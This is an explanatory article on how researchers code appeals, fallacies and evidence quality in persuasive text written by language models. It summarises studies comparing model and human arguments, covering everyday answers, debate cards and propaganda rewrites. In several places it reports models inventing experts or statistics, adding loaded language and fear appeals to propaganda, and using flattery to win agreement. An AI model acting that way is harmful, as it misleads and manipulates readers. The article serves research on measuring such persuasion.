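# Rhetorical strategies and fallacies in persuasive text written by language models

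## How researchers code appeals, evidence and fallacies

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write new text on request. People ask such models for advice, political arguments or a letter to the council, and the replies often contain reasons for believing or doing something. Researchers who study the rhetoric of these replies examine whether a model relies on figures or on appeals to emotion, which experts it names, how many of its factual claims are true, and whether its conclusions follow from the reasons it gives.

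Most of this research works by coding. A team draws up a coding scheme, which is a list of categories from rhetoric and logic with rules for applying them. Annotators read each text and attach labels, which the team then counts. The annotators may be people or a second language model, which researchers call a model judge. Researchers separately measure the persuasive effect, which is how far a text shifts readers' opinions, usually in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement relative to a control group.

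### Appeals, techniques and fallacies

An appeal is the basis a text offers for believing it. Aristotle distinguished three, which Reed College's *Aristotle & Persuasion* lists as argument, the speaker's character and the state of mind created in the hearer. Researchers mostly use the Greek names logos (reasoning and evidence), ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (the reader's emotions). A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can cite the risk of lung cancer (logos), mention thirty years of hospital work (ethos) or describe how the patient's children would grieve (pathos), and may well do all three at once.

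In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies used "logos" sometimes for evidence and sometimes for logical reasoning. Their scheme splits logos into causal arguments, which point to the good or bad consequences of an action, with or without evidence, and empirical arguments, which rely on statistics, examples, anecdotes or citations. They also split emotional appeals into emotional and moral arguments. They have no category for credibility, so a quotation from an expert, which other teams code as ethos, may be coded as empirical.

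A persuasion technique is a finer unit, a named move from a coder's list, such as framing, expert endorsement or encouragement. A technique is not necessarily a fault, but a fallacy is by definition a faulty argument, one whose reasons do not support its conclusion in the way claimed, whether or not the conclusion is true. *Fallacies*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a similar idea, an argument that seems better than it is.

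A few fallacies recur in studies of model-written text. Circular reasoning uses a conclusion to support itself, as in the claim that the Bible deserves belief because it is the word of God, and God exists because the Bible tells us so. Faulty generalization draws a general rule from too few cases, as when a traveller meets two rude waiters and concludes that the whole country is rude. False cause treats one thing as the cause of another without good grounds. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who credits daily vitamins for never having had the flu.

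An ad hominem argument attacks the person, for example by claiming that Thompson's plan for the wetlands must be bad because the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. The remaining examples come from *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), a manual for annotating news articles. A false dilemma presents only two options when there are more, as in the claim that either we raise new taxes or the roads will become unusable. Whataboutism answers a charge with a counter-charge, as when a government deflects criticism of its human rights record by bringing up slavery in the United States. A red herring changes the subject, as when a company responds to complaints about the quality of its product by announcing a sale.

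An appeal to emotion is a fallacy when it uses a feeling in place of evidence about a fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker cites the suffering of a man's family during the Depression as a reason to believe he did not embezzle some paintings. The suffering might be a reason for mercy, but it has no bearing on whether he did it. Other emotional appeals are legitimate. A charity that describes a hungry child gives its readers a real reason to donate, because the money is meant to relieve that hunger.

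Much the same is true of appeals to authority. Nobody can check everything, so it is sensible to take a cardiologist's word about the heart. The appeal is fallacious when the supposed authority has no expertise in the subject, or when experts disagree and the arguer relies on only some of them.

Whether a coding manual separates valid appeals from fallacious ones affects every count made with it. Piskorski and colleagues accept that citing a valid authority is not a fallacy and that citing an invalid one is, but they label both Appeal to Authority. A count of that label therefore measures how often the technique appears, not how many of the appeals were fallacious. They are more careful with emotion. Annotators label a mention of fear or values only if they can identify something it is meant to justify.

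### Lists and critical questions

Textbooks have traditionally taught fallacies as a list. Irving Copi's 1961 *Introduction to Logic* explained eighteen informal fallacies, which are fallacies that do not depend on a faulty logical form. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin called the usual textbook treatment "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". Maurice Finocchiaro then observed that the textbooks contained very few fallacies that anyone had actually committed, and he came to doubt that bad arguments fall into common types. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes Douglas Walton's objection that many of the so-called fallacies are in some instances perfectly reasonable arguments.

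Walton's alternative begins with kinds of argument that people use both well and badly. He calls them argumentation schemes and attaches a set of critical questions to each. The scheme for expert opinion runs roughly as follows:

- E is an expert in subject S.
- E asserts p on the basis of that knowledge.
- So, p.

In a simplified form of Walton's scheme for arguments from expert opinion, the support for a claim p is that E, an expert in subject S, asserts it. Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, mentions that Walton preferred a much more complicated version. A critic asks whether E is an expert in S and whether E was speaking in a professional capacity. If both answers are yes, the argument creates a presumption in favour of p, which later information can overturn. If either answer is unclear, the argument is weak, and if either is no, the presumption is lost. Even then, Walton calls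 a bad argument a fallacy only if it looks correct in its context and seriously obstructs the purpose of the conversation.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat the strength of an argument as a matter of probability, which depends on the argument's content and the listener's prior beliefs. Two arguments of the same type can then differ widely in strength, but a yes-or-no label in a coding scheme records only whether an annotator placed each one above or below some threshold.

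The list is easier to use for a team with ten thousand texts to code, because an annotator can apply most of it to the words on the page. Answering critical questions requires facts from outside the text, such as who E is, and finding them takes a lot of work. These facts are unusually important with model-written text, because a model can name an expert who does not exist or credit a real one with a view she never voiced. An annotator who uses only the list will mark an appeal to authority in either case, without checking the expert or the view.

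Intent is similarly difficult to code. Walton (1998), in *Fallacies*, counts both careless errors and more or less deliberate tricks as fallacies. Some coding categories include intent in their definitions, such as "Obfuscation, Intentional Vagueness, Confusion" in the news manual. An annotator who sees only a model's output cannot establish intent, so a label from such a category records only a judgment that the text is vague. Testing whether anything in the model aims at vagueness requires experiments that control its instructions.

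### Coding schemes and their sizes

Ji and colleagues use a scheme with four categories. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, use six broad categories, which they divide into 23 techniques. The six are attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call (an encouragement to act or think in a certain way) and manipulative wording. False dilemma belongs to simplification, while red herring and whataboutism belong to distraction. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, use only the six broad categories. The organizers of a later competition in Slavic languages added false equivalence and appeal to pity, and their *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* has 25 techniques.

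Zeng and colleagues (2024) list 40 persuasion techniques. Later papers disagree on how many families these fall into. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues count 13 in *Must Read* (2025), while Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra count 15 in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026). Schemes that cover only fallacies tend to be shorter. Mouchel and colleagues define 13 types, and *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) has 20.

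The two schemes differ more in what they count as a technique than in how many they list. Most of the 23 techniques in the news scheme are things a careful editor would cut, whereas the list of 40 includes logical appeal and encouragement as well as outright false information. So the model replies in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday conversations could be mostly sensible, even though nearly all of them contained at least one technique.

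Labels also change between versions of a scheme. An older list of propaganda techniques counted accusations of hypocrisy as whataboutism. Piskorski and colleagues made these accusations a separate technique and kept whataboutism for attempts to change the topic. The same articles can therefore contain less whataboutism under the new list than under the old one. Bozdag and colleagues reviewed more than 150 publications on persuasion and computing and concluded that the field still lacks a unified framework. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same scheme, and preferably the same manual.

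### Four faults of evidence

A writer can reason flawlessly from bad evidence. Ji and colleagues treat rhetorical strategy as independent of truth, so an argument still counts as empirical when its data are fabricated. Researchers therefore need to code truth separately, and evidence can be flawed in four ways.

A text might claim that 23 percent of a town's residents support a new stadium, according to a council survey. This evidence is fabricated if there was no survey and the writer made up the number. Studies, quotations and experiences can also be fabricated, as when a model writes "as a nurse, I have seen this many times." The statistic is misattributed if the number is real but comes from a different town or from a lobby group's poll. It is mistaken if the council did run the survey but found 32 percent. It is true but selectively chosen if the survey found 23 percent in winter and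 the writer leaves out three later surveys that found a majority in favor.

An "inaccurate claim" is a checkable statement that fact-checkers rate as false or misleading, whatever caused the error. To rate accuracy, a fact-checker compares the claim with the best available record. If the true figure is 32 percent, a claim of 23 percent gets a low score whether the writer made the number up or swapped two digits. A writer who invents a figure that happens to be 32 percent has fabricated evidence but still gets full marks. Selective evidence also passes unless the fact-checker marks claims down for being misleading.

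A checker has to look for the source to tell whether a model invented a piece of evidence or reported real evidence wrongly. This is feasible for a named study, because the checker can search for its title, authors and journal. A study that turns up nowhere is probably invented. A percentage given without a source leaves the checker nothing to search for. Even when a thorough search finds nothing, the model may have garbled something real from its training text. Asking the model where a number came from does not settle the matter, because someone would have to check that answer too.

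Interpreting an accuracy score also requires knowing the claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. Some papers call this information density. At 90 percent accuracy, a message with ten claims contains one inaccurate claim, while a message with thirty contains three.

### A worked example

A congestion charge is a fee for driving into a city centre at busy hours. The short argument below for such a charge is invented for illustration, including its cities, figure and expert.

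> (1) Children in Port Ellery walk to school through choking traffic fumes. (2) After Marrowby began charging drivers, traffic in its centre fell 23 percent. (3) Dr. Ruth Penhallow, a transport economist, calls the charge the best tool a city has against congestion. (4) Either we charge drivers to enter the centre, or we accept gridlock for good.

| Sentence | Appeal | Label from the 23 techniques | Fallacy? | What a fact-checker would look up |
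|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pathos | Loaded language ("choking") | No | Air quality on the way to school |
| 2 | Logos | None, or causal oversimplification | Coders may differ | The 23 percent and its source |
| 3 | Ethos | Appeal to authority | Depends on the critical questions | Whether she exists, her field, her words |
| 4 | Logos in form | False dilemma | Yes | Little, since it is mostly a prediction |

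The fumes in sentence 1 are a fair reason to want less traffic if cars cause them, so the emotional wording is a rhetorical technique but not a fallacy.

Sentence 2 is harder to code because it reports only that one thing followed another, while the argument needs the first to have caused the second. The news manual describes causal oversimplification by a pattern: Y occurred after X, therefore X was the only cause of Y. A strict coder finds no "therefore" in the sentence and doesn't mark it. Another coder infers the missing step from context and marks a false cause, since something else, such as a tram line opened in Marrowby the same year, might have reduced traffic. Both have read the manual correctly, but they can't tell from the text whether the figure has any of the four faults. For instance, traffic might have fallen by 23 percent in the first month and returned by the summer.

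A coder working from a list labels sentence 3 "appeal to authority" without checking further. A coder who follows Walton has to find out whether Penhallow studies road traffic, and whether she was speaking as an economist or as a paid campaigner for the charge.

Sentence 4 is a false dilemma because the city could also try bus lanes, higher parking fees or staggered school hours. An annotator might also label it an appeal to fear. The manual allows this and gives both labels to "Either we go to war or we will perish".

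The share of this sample that counts as fallacious depends on the unit of counting. It is 100 percent if the unit is the text and 25 percent if the unit is the sentence, or 50 percent with the stricter reading of sentence 2. Port Ellery may be right to introduce the charge even if the argument for it is fallacious.

### Human coders and kappa

Because readers differ as they do over sentence 2, research teams usually have at least two people code the same texts and then measure how well they match. The simplest measure is the share of texts on which they agree, but it flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Lecture slides from UMass explain the idea: labelling at chance level should score 0, and the score shows how far up the coders got in the space between chance and full agreement. In symbols,

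κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders check 100 texts for fallacies. Both find a fallacy in 5 texts, neither finds one in 85, only the first coder finds one in another 5, and only the second finds one in the last 5. They agree on 90 percent of the texts, and each marks a fallacy in 10 percent. If they had labeled texts at random at that rate, both would have said "fallacy" in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of cases and "no fallacy" in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 percent, for a chance agreement of 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

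The same ten disagreements give quite different values when fallacies are more common or rarer:

| Both see a fallacy | Neither does | Split evenly | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

When a category is rare, coders who almost always answer "no" will usually match each other, even if they don't read very closely. Agreement by chance is then already close to full agreement, so a few disagreements can bring the coders down to chance level. The low values partly reflect this effect, but they also reflect real disagreement about which texts to flag. In the first row, the coders agree on 45 of the 55 texts that at least one of them flagged. In the second row they agree on 5 of 15, and in the third on 1 of 11, which is a poor result if the aim is to find fallacies.

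Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category is very common. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion among AI agents, had people check whether a model judge had labelled persuasion techniques correctly. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer on 75 percent of 208 labels, but kappa was only 0.19. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 69 percent. It was that high because the annotators accepted most of the labels, so two of them would often have given the same answer by chance.

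Published agreement scores are often modest, even among trained annotators. Piskorski and colleagues had about 40 annotators, most of them media analysts, fact-checkers or linguists, label articles for 23 techniques. Before experienced curators resolved the conflicts, agreement was 0.342 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle many coders. The recommended value is 0.667. Two curators who worked on the Italian articles reached 0.588. Annotators seem to agree more easily that an item contains no technique than on which technique it contains. In *UkrMeme* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 Ukrainian memes, and their kappa was 0.776 for "no propaganda" but about 0.51 for smears and for appeals to fear or prejudice, the two techniques they agreed on best.

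A single kappa for a long list can hide all this. Poungpeth and colleagues report 0.597 when they average over techniques, which gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones, and 0.847 when they pool all the decisions. Both values were calculated after the two coders had discussed their disagreements, so they overstate how well the coders would agree on new texts. Kappa also depends on the formula. Randolph's version, which Mouchel and colleagues use, sets chance agreement at 50 percent for a yes-or-no question, even when one answer is rare. On the 100 texts above, it gives 0.80, while the ordinary version gives 0.44.

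High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. Two coders who both believe that any mention of an expert is a fallacy will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but mislabel every sound citation of an expert. Training sessions and weekly meetings make a team more consistent, but they can spread a misreading as easily as a correct reading.

Some texts may have no single correct fallacy label. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, two experts discussed their differences in every round and corrected careless errors, but much of the disagreement remained because both readings were defensible. For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of news comments, crowd workers wrote each comment to contain an assigned fallacy, but annotators sometimes found a different one. This leaves open whether the writer's intent or the reader's interpretation determines which fallacy a text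 contains.

### Model judges

Human coding is slow and expensive, so many teams have a model label the texts and compare its labels with people's on a sample. Ji and colleagues had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each playing a different fictional American, rate how strongly arguments used each of their four strategies. On 587 arguments that at least three people had also rated, the rank correlation between the model's average and the human average ranged from 0.60 for emotional arguments to 0.72 for moral ones (1 would mean an identical ordering). This makes the ratings accurate enough to compare large groups of texts, but not to rely on for a single text.

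Mouchel and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the fallacy labels that GPT-4 had assigned, and the majority of three annotators agreed in 95.5 percent of cases. This is an easy test for GPT-4, since accepting a plausible label takes less effort than finding one unaided. When the researchers classified 200 arguments themselves, they found that GPT-4 often mistook what they considered a false cause for a faulty generalization. Confusing two fallacies distorts the breakdown by type but doesn't change the total. Fallacy counts do need correcting when a judge flags sound arguments, because that inflates the total.

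Models' judgments can also depend on the order of the messages and on which model is judging. Labruna and colleagues first asked models which of two messages was more persuasive, but the models tended to choose the second whatever it contained, so the team switched to scoring each message separately. When they compared the scores that five models gave for the six broad strategies, agreement between most pairs of models was moderate, as measured by kappa.

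In *Inter-Agent Influence*, much of the disagreement between people and the model judge came from three persuasion techniques. The examples in the instructions were somewhat broader than the definitions, and the judge tended to follow the examples while people tended to follow the definitions. A human team can clear up such a misunderstanding at its next meeting, but a model judge repeats it in every text in the study, and running the same judge again is unlikely to expose it.

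## Comparing the appeals that models and people use

Researchers test whether models argue differently from people by applying the same list of techniques to texts by both. Ideally the texts also answer the same question at about the same length, but few studies meet all these conditions. The results depend heavily on the task. Models rely on reasons and evidence more than people do when answering everyday questions, but when asked to write propaganda, they use more emotional language than human propagandists do.

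### An audit of everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues studied how much persuasion appears in conversations where nobody has asked for it. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and the others on mental health, marketing and politics. They turned each of the 40 posts into a one-sentence question, such as why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years.

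Each of the 40 questions opened simulated conversations with five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3). A separately prompted model played the user in one of 15 styles, which included arguing, venting, asking for facts and telling a personal story. Each combination of question, style and model ran twice, once with a plain instruction to write the next reply and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. The human texts were the top comments under the original posts, up to ten per post and 372 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, labelled each text with up to three techniques from the list of 40.

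Under the plain instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies (99.96 percent) contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4 percent of the comments. The worked examples in the judge's instructions show how little it takes to count. An explanation of how nicotine patches ease withdrawal is a logical appeal. Asking a smoker why she is thinking of quitting now is "reflective thinking", and telling her that it takes strength to consider another attempt is encouragement. The differences between techniques are more informative than the total:

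| Technique | Model replies minus comments, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing | +29.4 |
| Reflective thinking | +18.6 |
| Evidence-based persuasion | +11.2 |
| Alliance building | +9.4 |
| Encouragement | +9.1 |
| Non-expert testimony | −7.8 |
| Negative emotion | −10.3 |

Logical appeal appeared in 68.9 percent of model replies and 22.6 percent of people's comments. Part of this gap exists because many comments contained no technique. Among comments with at least one, about 36 percent used logical appeal, still only about half the models' rate. People tried to stir up negative feelings and offered their own experience as evidence more often than models did. They also occasionally used time pressure and appeals to what one ought to do, which were rare or absent in the model replies. People occasionally made threats, and no model did. Models and people used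 compliments about equally often.

The subject of the conversation strongly affected which techniques the models used. Logical appeal appeared in 75.9 percent of replies about politics, 78.0 percent about marketing and 82.0 percent in the forum for simple explanations. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies, compared with 19.6 percent overall. The simulated user's style had a much smaller effect. Models more often complimented users who told personal stories (up 16.4 points) and gave more evidence to those who asked for facts (up 11.8 points), but logical appeal remained the most common technique for all 15 styles.

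The five models also differed from one another. Compared with the overall rates, Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 points more often and evidence 8.0 points more often. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11.1 points more often and also affirmed what the user had said more often. GPT-5 stood out for its use of framing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for reciprocity and questions that prompt reflection. Qwen3's mix of techniques was the closest to that of the Reddit comments and Gemini's was the furthest, although none was very close. Since the models received the same questions and instructions, these differences presumably come from how each company trained its model.

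When instructed to persuade, the models relied more on appeals they already used. Logical appeal rose by 8.4 points to 77.4 percent of replies, and framing rose by 18.4 points. Replies that encouraged users to think the matter over for themselves (reflective thinking) fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 percent. This makes sense because the model was instructed to convince the user that its answer was correct. But the prompt also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and called for clarity, which would encourage explanation even without an instruction to persuade.

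Poungpeth and colleagues connect their results to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people are persuaded either by weighing arguments (the central route) or by cues such as emotion and social pressure (the peripheral route). They place persuasion by language models mostly on the central route and human persuasion nearer the peripheral one. But the theory describes how readers process a message, and the audit didn't study readers. Someone who sees three statistics in a reply may check the reasoning or simply conclude that the writer knows a lot, and the reply would get the same label in either case.

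### How text length affects the comparison

A longer text has more room for persuasive techniques. Chatbots tend to write long replies, while a Reddit comment may be a single line, so the share of texts that contain a technique can differ even if models and people use it equally often per sentence.

Suppose an assistant writes ten 300-word replies with three statistics in each, and a forum user writes ten 40-word comments, six of which contain one statistic each.

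| | Assistant | Forum user |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 3,000 | 400 |
| Total statistics | 30 | 6 |
| Texts with at least one statistic | 100% | 60% |
| Statistics per 100 words | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The assistant has the higher rate of statistics per text, but the forum user has the higher rate per 100 words. Cutting the assistant's replies into 40-word pieces would produce 75 pieces, of which at most 30 (40 percent) would contain a statistic. The forum user therefore cites statistics more often in texts of equal length.

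The rate per text better measures what readers encounter, because someone who asks one question and reads one answer gets three statistics from the assistant and at most one from the forum user. A claim about style, such as that models use evidence more than emotion, needs either a rate per word or texts of similar length. The audit reports rates per text, which show that people who consult a chatbot will encounter a lot of reasoning. But the more the chatbot's replies exceed the human texts in length, the more these rates exaggerate any difference in style.

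Negative emotion and personal testimony were more common in the Reddit comments, even though the models' texts were longer and had more room for every technique. Length therefore can't explain all of the audit's results, which is good evidence that models and Reddit users prefer different techniques.

Because each text can get at most three labels, a long reply with seven techniques gets the same number as a shorter one with three, and the results cannot be converted into rates per word. The limit also means that labeling some techniques can leave others out. If the judge uses its three labels on logic, framing and evidence, a question at the end of the reply goes unrecorded. This may explain some of the fall in reflective thinking under the persuasive prompt, since framing rose by a similar amount.

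Persuasive messages written by models and by people often differ in length. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the models' messages were substantially longer than the human persuaders' and more complex in wording. Its analysis suggests that length alone does not explain why the models were more persuasive, but a count of techniques per message would still tend to be higher for the models because longer messages have room for more techniques.

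### Who wrote the comments, and in reply to what

The Reddit users were responding to the original post, while the models got a cleaned-up question based on it. For instance, one politics post was an angry headline about demands for a White House adviser to resign, and the models were asked whether the allegation against him was true. This rewording probably accounts for some of the difference in negative emotion, because an angry post tends to draw angrier replies than a factual question does.

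Upvoted comments are also an unusual sample of human writing. Reddit users may upvote a joke or a striking personal story even if it answers nothing, while someone advising a friend privately might explain much more. A better comparison would put human and model-written comments in the same threads, as researchers did when they covertly posted model-written comments on Reddit.

Some difference in personal testimony is inevitable. A commenter on the mental health forum may have had insomnia for years, but a model would have to invent the experience. The lower rate in model text could therefore come from avoiding fabrication as much as from favoring other kinds of evidence.

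The main weakness in the evidence on models is that the users were simulated. A model playing an argumentative person may give up sooner or stay more polite than a real person would, which could be why the 15 styles made so little difference. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over directly to real conversations.

The judge was also less reliable on the comments. In a check against two human annotators, at least one of its labels was right for 98.1 percent of the model replies but only 73.3 percent of the comments. The comments were not harder for people, who agreed on them better than on the model replies. The 63.4 percent figure is too low if the judge mostly missed techniques, and too high if it mostly labeled ones that weren't there. Even on the model replies, its precision was only 58.3 percent, so roughly four in ten of its labels matched neither annotator's.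 The 46-point gap in logical appeal is too large for a fair amount of error to erase, but I would not rely on gaps of under ten points.

### Essays and debates

Giving people and models the same task removes many of these problems. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 wrote unaided, and the other 55 could use an OpenAI model however they liked. About half of those 55 let the model write a large part of the text. Their essays contained more statistics and expert opinion than the control group's, which drew more on personal experience.

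This study found the same pattern as the audit, without using Reddit voters or simulated users. But its participants chose how much to use the model, so those who handed over most of an essay may have had less to say from experience in the first place.

In American college debate, students prepare evidence cards by marking an article's key points, highlighting the words they will read aloud and writing a short claim at the top. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025), a small study, compared 30 of these cards with cards that a GPT-4 model made from the same articles. Cause-and-effect reasoning appeared in 97 percent of the students' cards but only 37 percent of the model's. The model relied more on widely accepted facts (47 percent against 20 percent). Both used statistics in 17 percent of their cards, and their use of emotional appeals hardly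 differed.

Here length favoured the students. Their key points averaged 138 words to the model's 71, and their passages for reading aloud averaged 67 words to the model's 24. A causal argument needs both a cause and an effect, and a 24-word extract may well omit one of them. The students had also trained for this task, and all the cards came from a single debate topic. The result doesn't overturn the audit, but it supports Ji and colleagues' decision to code causal and empirical arguments separately, because a model can cite more facts than a person and still connect them less well.

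People also argue differently when they know they are in a debate. When people and models conversed in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), logical appeal was among the most common strategies for both. The Reddit users' preference for emotion and testimony may therefore be partly due to the forum.

The most common strategies were not the most convincing. Participants in those debates rated 34 percent of the models' logical appeals as persuasive, compared with 50 percent of the messages in which the model used a participant's own personal story. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), advisers argued for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Even on these questions, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, and an adviser may find it easier to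 flatter someone who is already starting to agree.

### Propaganda

Much of this pattern reverses in propaganda. Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025), in *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, began with 19 one-sided news articles published before ChatGPT's release. Fact-checkers had rated them half true or mixed, typically because they left out important details. ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Falcon were each told to rewrite all 19, keeping the topic, bias and style but making the tone stronger and more persuasive. One researcher labelled all 114 texts, originals and rewrites, by hand, using the news scheme of Piskorski and colleagues.

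All five models used more persuasion techniques on average than the original writers. The biggest increase was in loaded language, most of it negative, such as "chilling development". Appeals to authority and appeals to fear or prejudice also became more common. Grok and DeepSeek changed the most, and Le Chat and Falcon the least. Rarer techniques such as name-calling tended to disappear, which left the rewritten articles more alike than the originals. These results are preliminary. They include directions of change but no counts for each technique, and a second annotator had not yet checked the labels.

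The models used more techniques in slightly shorter articles, so length doesn't explain the difference. The originals contain 8,835 words and the whole collection 50,798, or about 465 words per human article and 442 per model article. A bigger concern is that the models were told to outdo the originals, while the human writers had no chance to do the same. The study shows which techniques models choose when asked to make an article more persuasive, but it can't show that they are inclined to be more manipulative than people.

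In the University of Oslo's *AI makes fake news more credible*, Alvestad describes later findings that the models' appeals to authority are often generic, such as "according to researchers". These appeals fail Walton's critical questions from the start because there is no named expert to ask about. The models' articles also tend to end with appeals to values such as fairness or public trust. American readers who didn't know the source of the texts rated the model-written ones as more credible and more informative than the human ones, but not as especially emotional, so more loaded language may not make a text feel more emotional to its readers.

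Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, compared propaganda on a larger scale, using software instead of a human coder to count techniques sentence by sentence. They extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write a propaganda article and a neutral article from them. In the propaganda, all three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than human propagandists. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as people did, and Mistral about twice as often. Name-calling was less common in Llama's and Mistral's articles than in the human ones, which agrees with Alvestad and colleagues' findings. GPT-4o's use of name-calling was close to the human level.

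In the neutral articles, all three models used less loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration than human journalists. The same models were more emotional than people under the first prompt, which told them to write in a passionate and urgent tone. The prompt for the neutral articles told them to remove emotionally charged language. The counts therefore largely measure how well the models followed these instructions.

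The detector agreed well with human annotators on loaded language, with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.75, but less well on flag-waving, fear and name-calling, where kappa was only 0.40 to 0.52. It sometimes flagged harmless phrases, such as "our state" in a sentence about an earthquake. Its counts are also per article, so they depend on article length, while those of Alvestad and colleagues largely do not. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement on loaded language and fear makes those findings more credible than either study would alone.

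### Asking for reason or emotion

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how the prompt affects the arguments models write. Twelve models argued about controversial topics such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. One prompt asked for rational arguments, another asked for emotional ones, and a baseline prompt asked for arguments to change someone's mind without specifying a kind. The study included no human texts, so it shows how models respond to instructions but not whether they use more emotional appeals than people do.

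The team measured the replies with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as anger or causation. Using percentages largely corrects for differences in length. As expected, the emotional prompt produced the most emotional language, but it also produced the most words for thinking, including words of insight and certainty, which was less predictable. The word counts don't establish the researchers' conclusion that emotional prompts can produce complex rational arguments, because a plea such as "think how you would feel if you knew" contains many words for thinking but gives no reasons. Most models used a higher percentage of causation words, which are closer to actual reasoning, with the rational prompt or the baseline than with the emotional prompt.

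The baseline replies had the least emotional language overall, but they had the most anger words in most models and the most negative tone in eight of the 12. They also tended to have slightly more sadness than the rational replies. The models had instructions to persuade, but none to express anger or sadness. The amounts are small. Even with the emotional prompt, the highest average for sadness was 0.33 percent, or about one word in 300.

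The comparison with the baseline is also less controlled than the one between the rational and emotional prompts. Those two differ in a single word, whereas the baseline also leaves out the reader's gender and personality. Some of the extra anger may come from the lack of a specific reader.

Four researchers also read 517 of the rational and emotional replies and looked for six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. They counted a principle as present if at least three of them saw it. Social proof, the argument that many other people already agree or take part, appeared in 59 percent of replies, and authority in 45.6 percent. Appeals to the reader's past commitments appeared in 41.8 percent and appeals to liking in 27.1 percent, while scarcity and reciprocity were rare. With the rational prompt, the models mostly used authority and social proof. With the emotional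 prompt, they used social proof, commitment, liking and scarcity more often. These are rates per reply, and the researchers note that the replies varied in length.

Models also add emotional language when they are only editing. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the expert feedback the students had received. When the students revised their own essays, the density of emotional words typically changed by less than 5 percent. In the models' general revisions, positive words increased by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent. The shift was even larger without the feedback, so the experts' comments can't have caused it. The models' edits also made the essays more formal, raising their scores on a measure of analytical language.

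## Measuring wording, confidence and argument quality

Researchers can also measure a text's wording directly, for example by calculating its average sentence length or counting words like "definitely". A program does this, so two teams that run it on the same text get the same number and don't need to calculate kappa. The number is harder to interpret. A readability formula captures only part of what makes a text hard to read, and model-written arguments may score differently from human ones only because models use the same style whatever they are writing.

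### Readability and moral vocabulary

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand a text. It uses only two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

"Traffic fell after the charge began" has six words and nine syllables, for a grade of 4.5. "Congestion declined considerably following implementation of the charge" makes the same point in eight words and 21 syllables, for a grade of 18.5. A high grade therefore indicates difficult wording, which may express a simple argument.

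An early study of this kind, *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024), used data from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Participants read arguments for 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. People wrote some of the arguments and Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus wrote others, and the two sets were about equally persuasive. Claude's arguments had an average reading grade level of 13.3, compared with 12.2 for people's. They also had a more varied vocabulary, scoring 111 against 103 on a measure roughly equal to the number of different words a text would contain if it used them all equally often.

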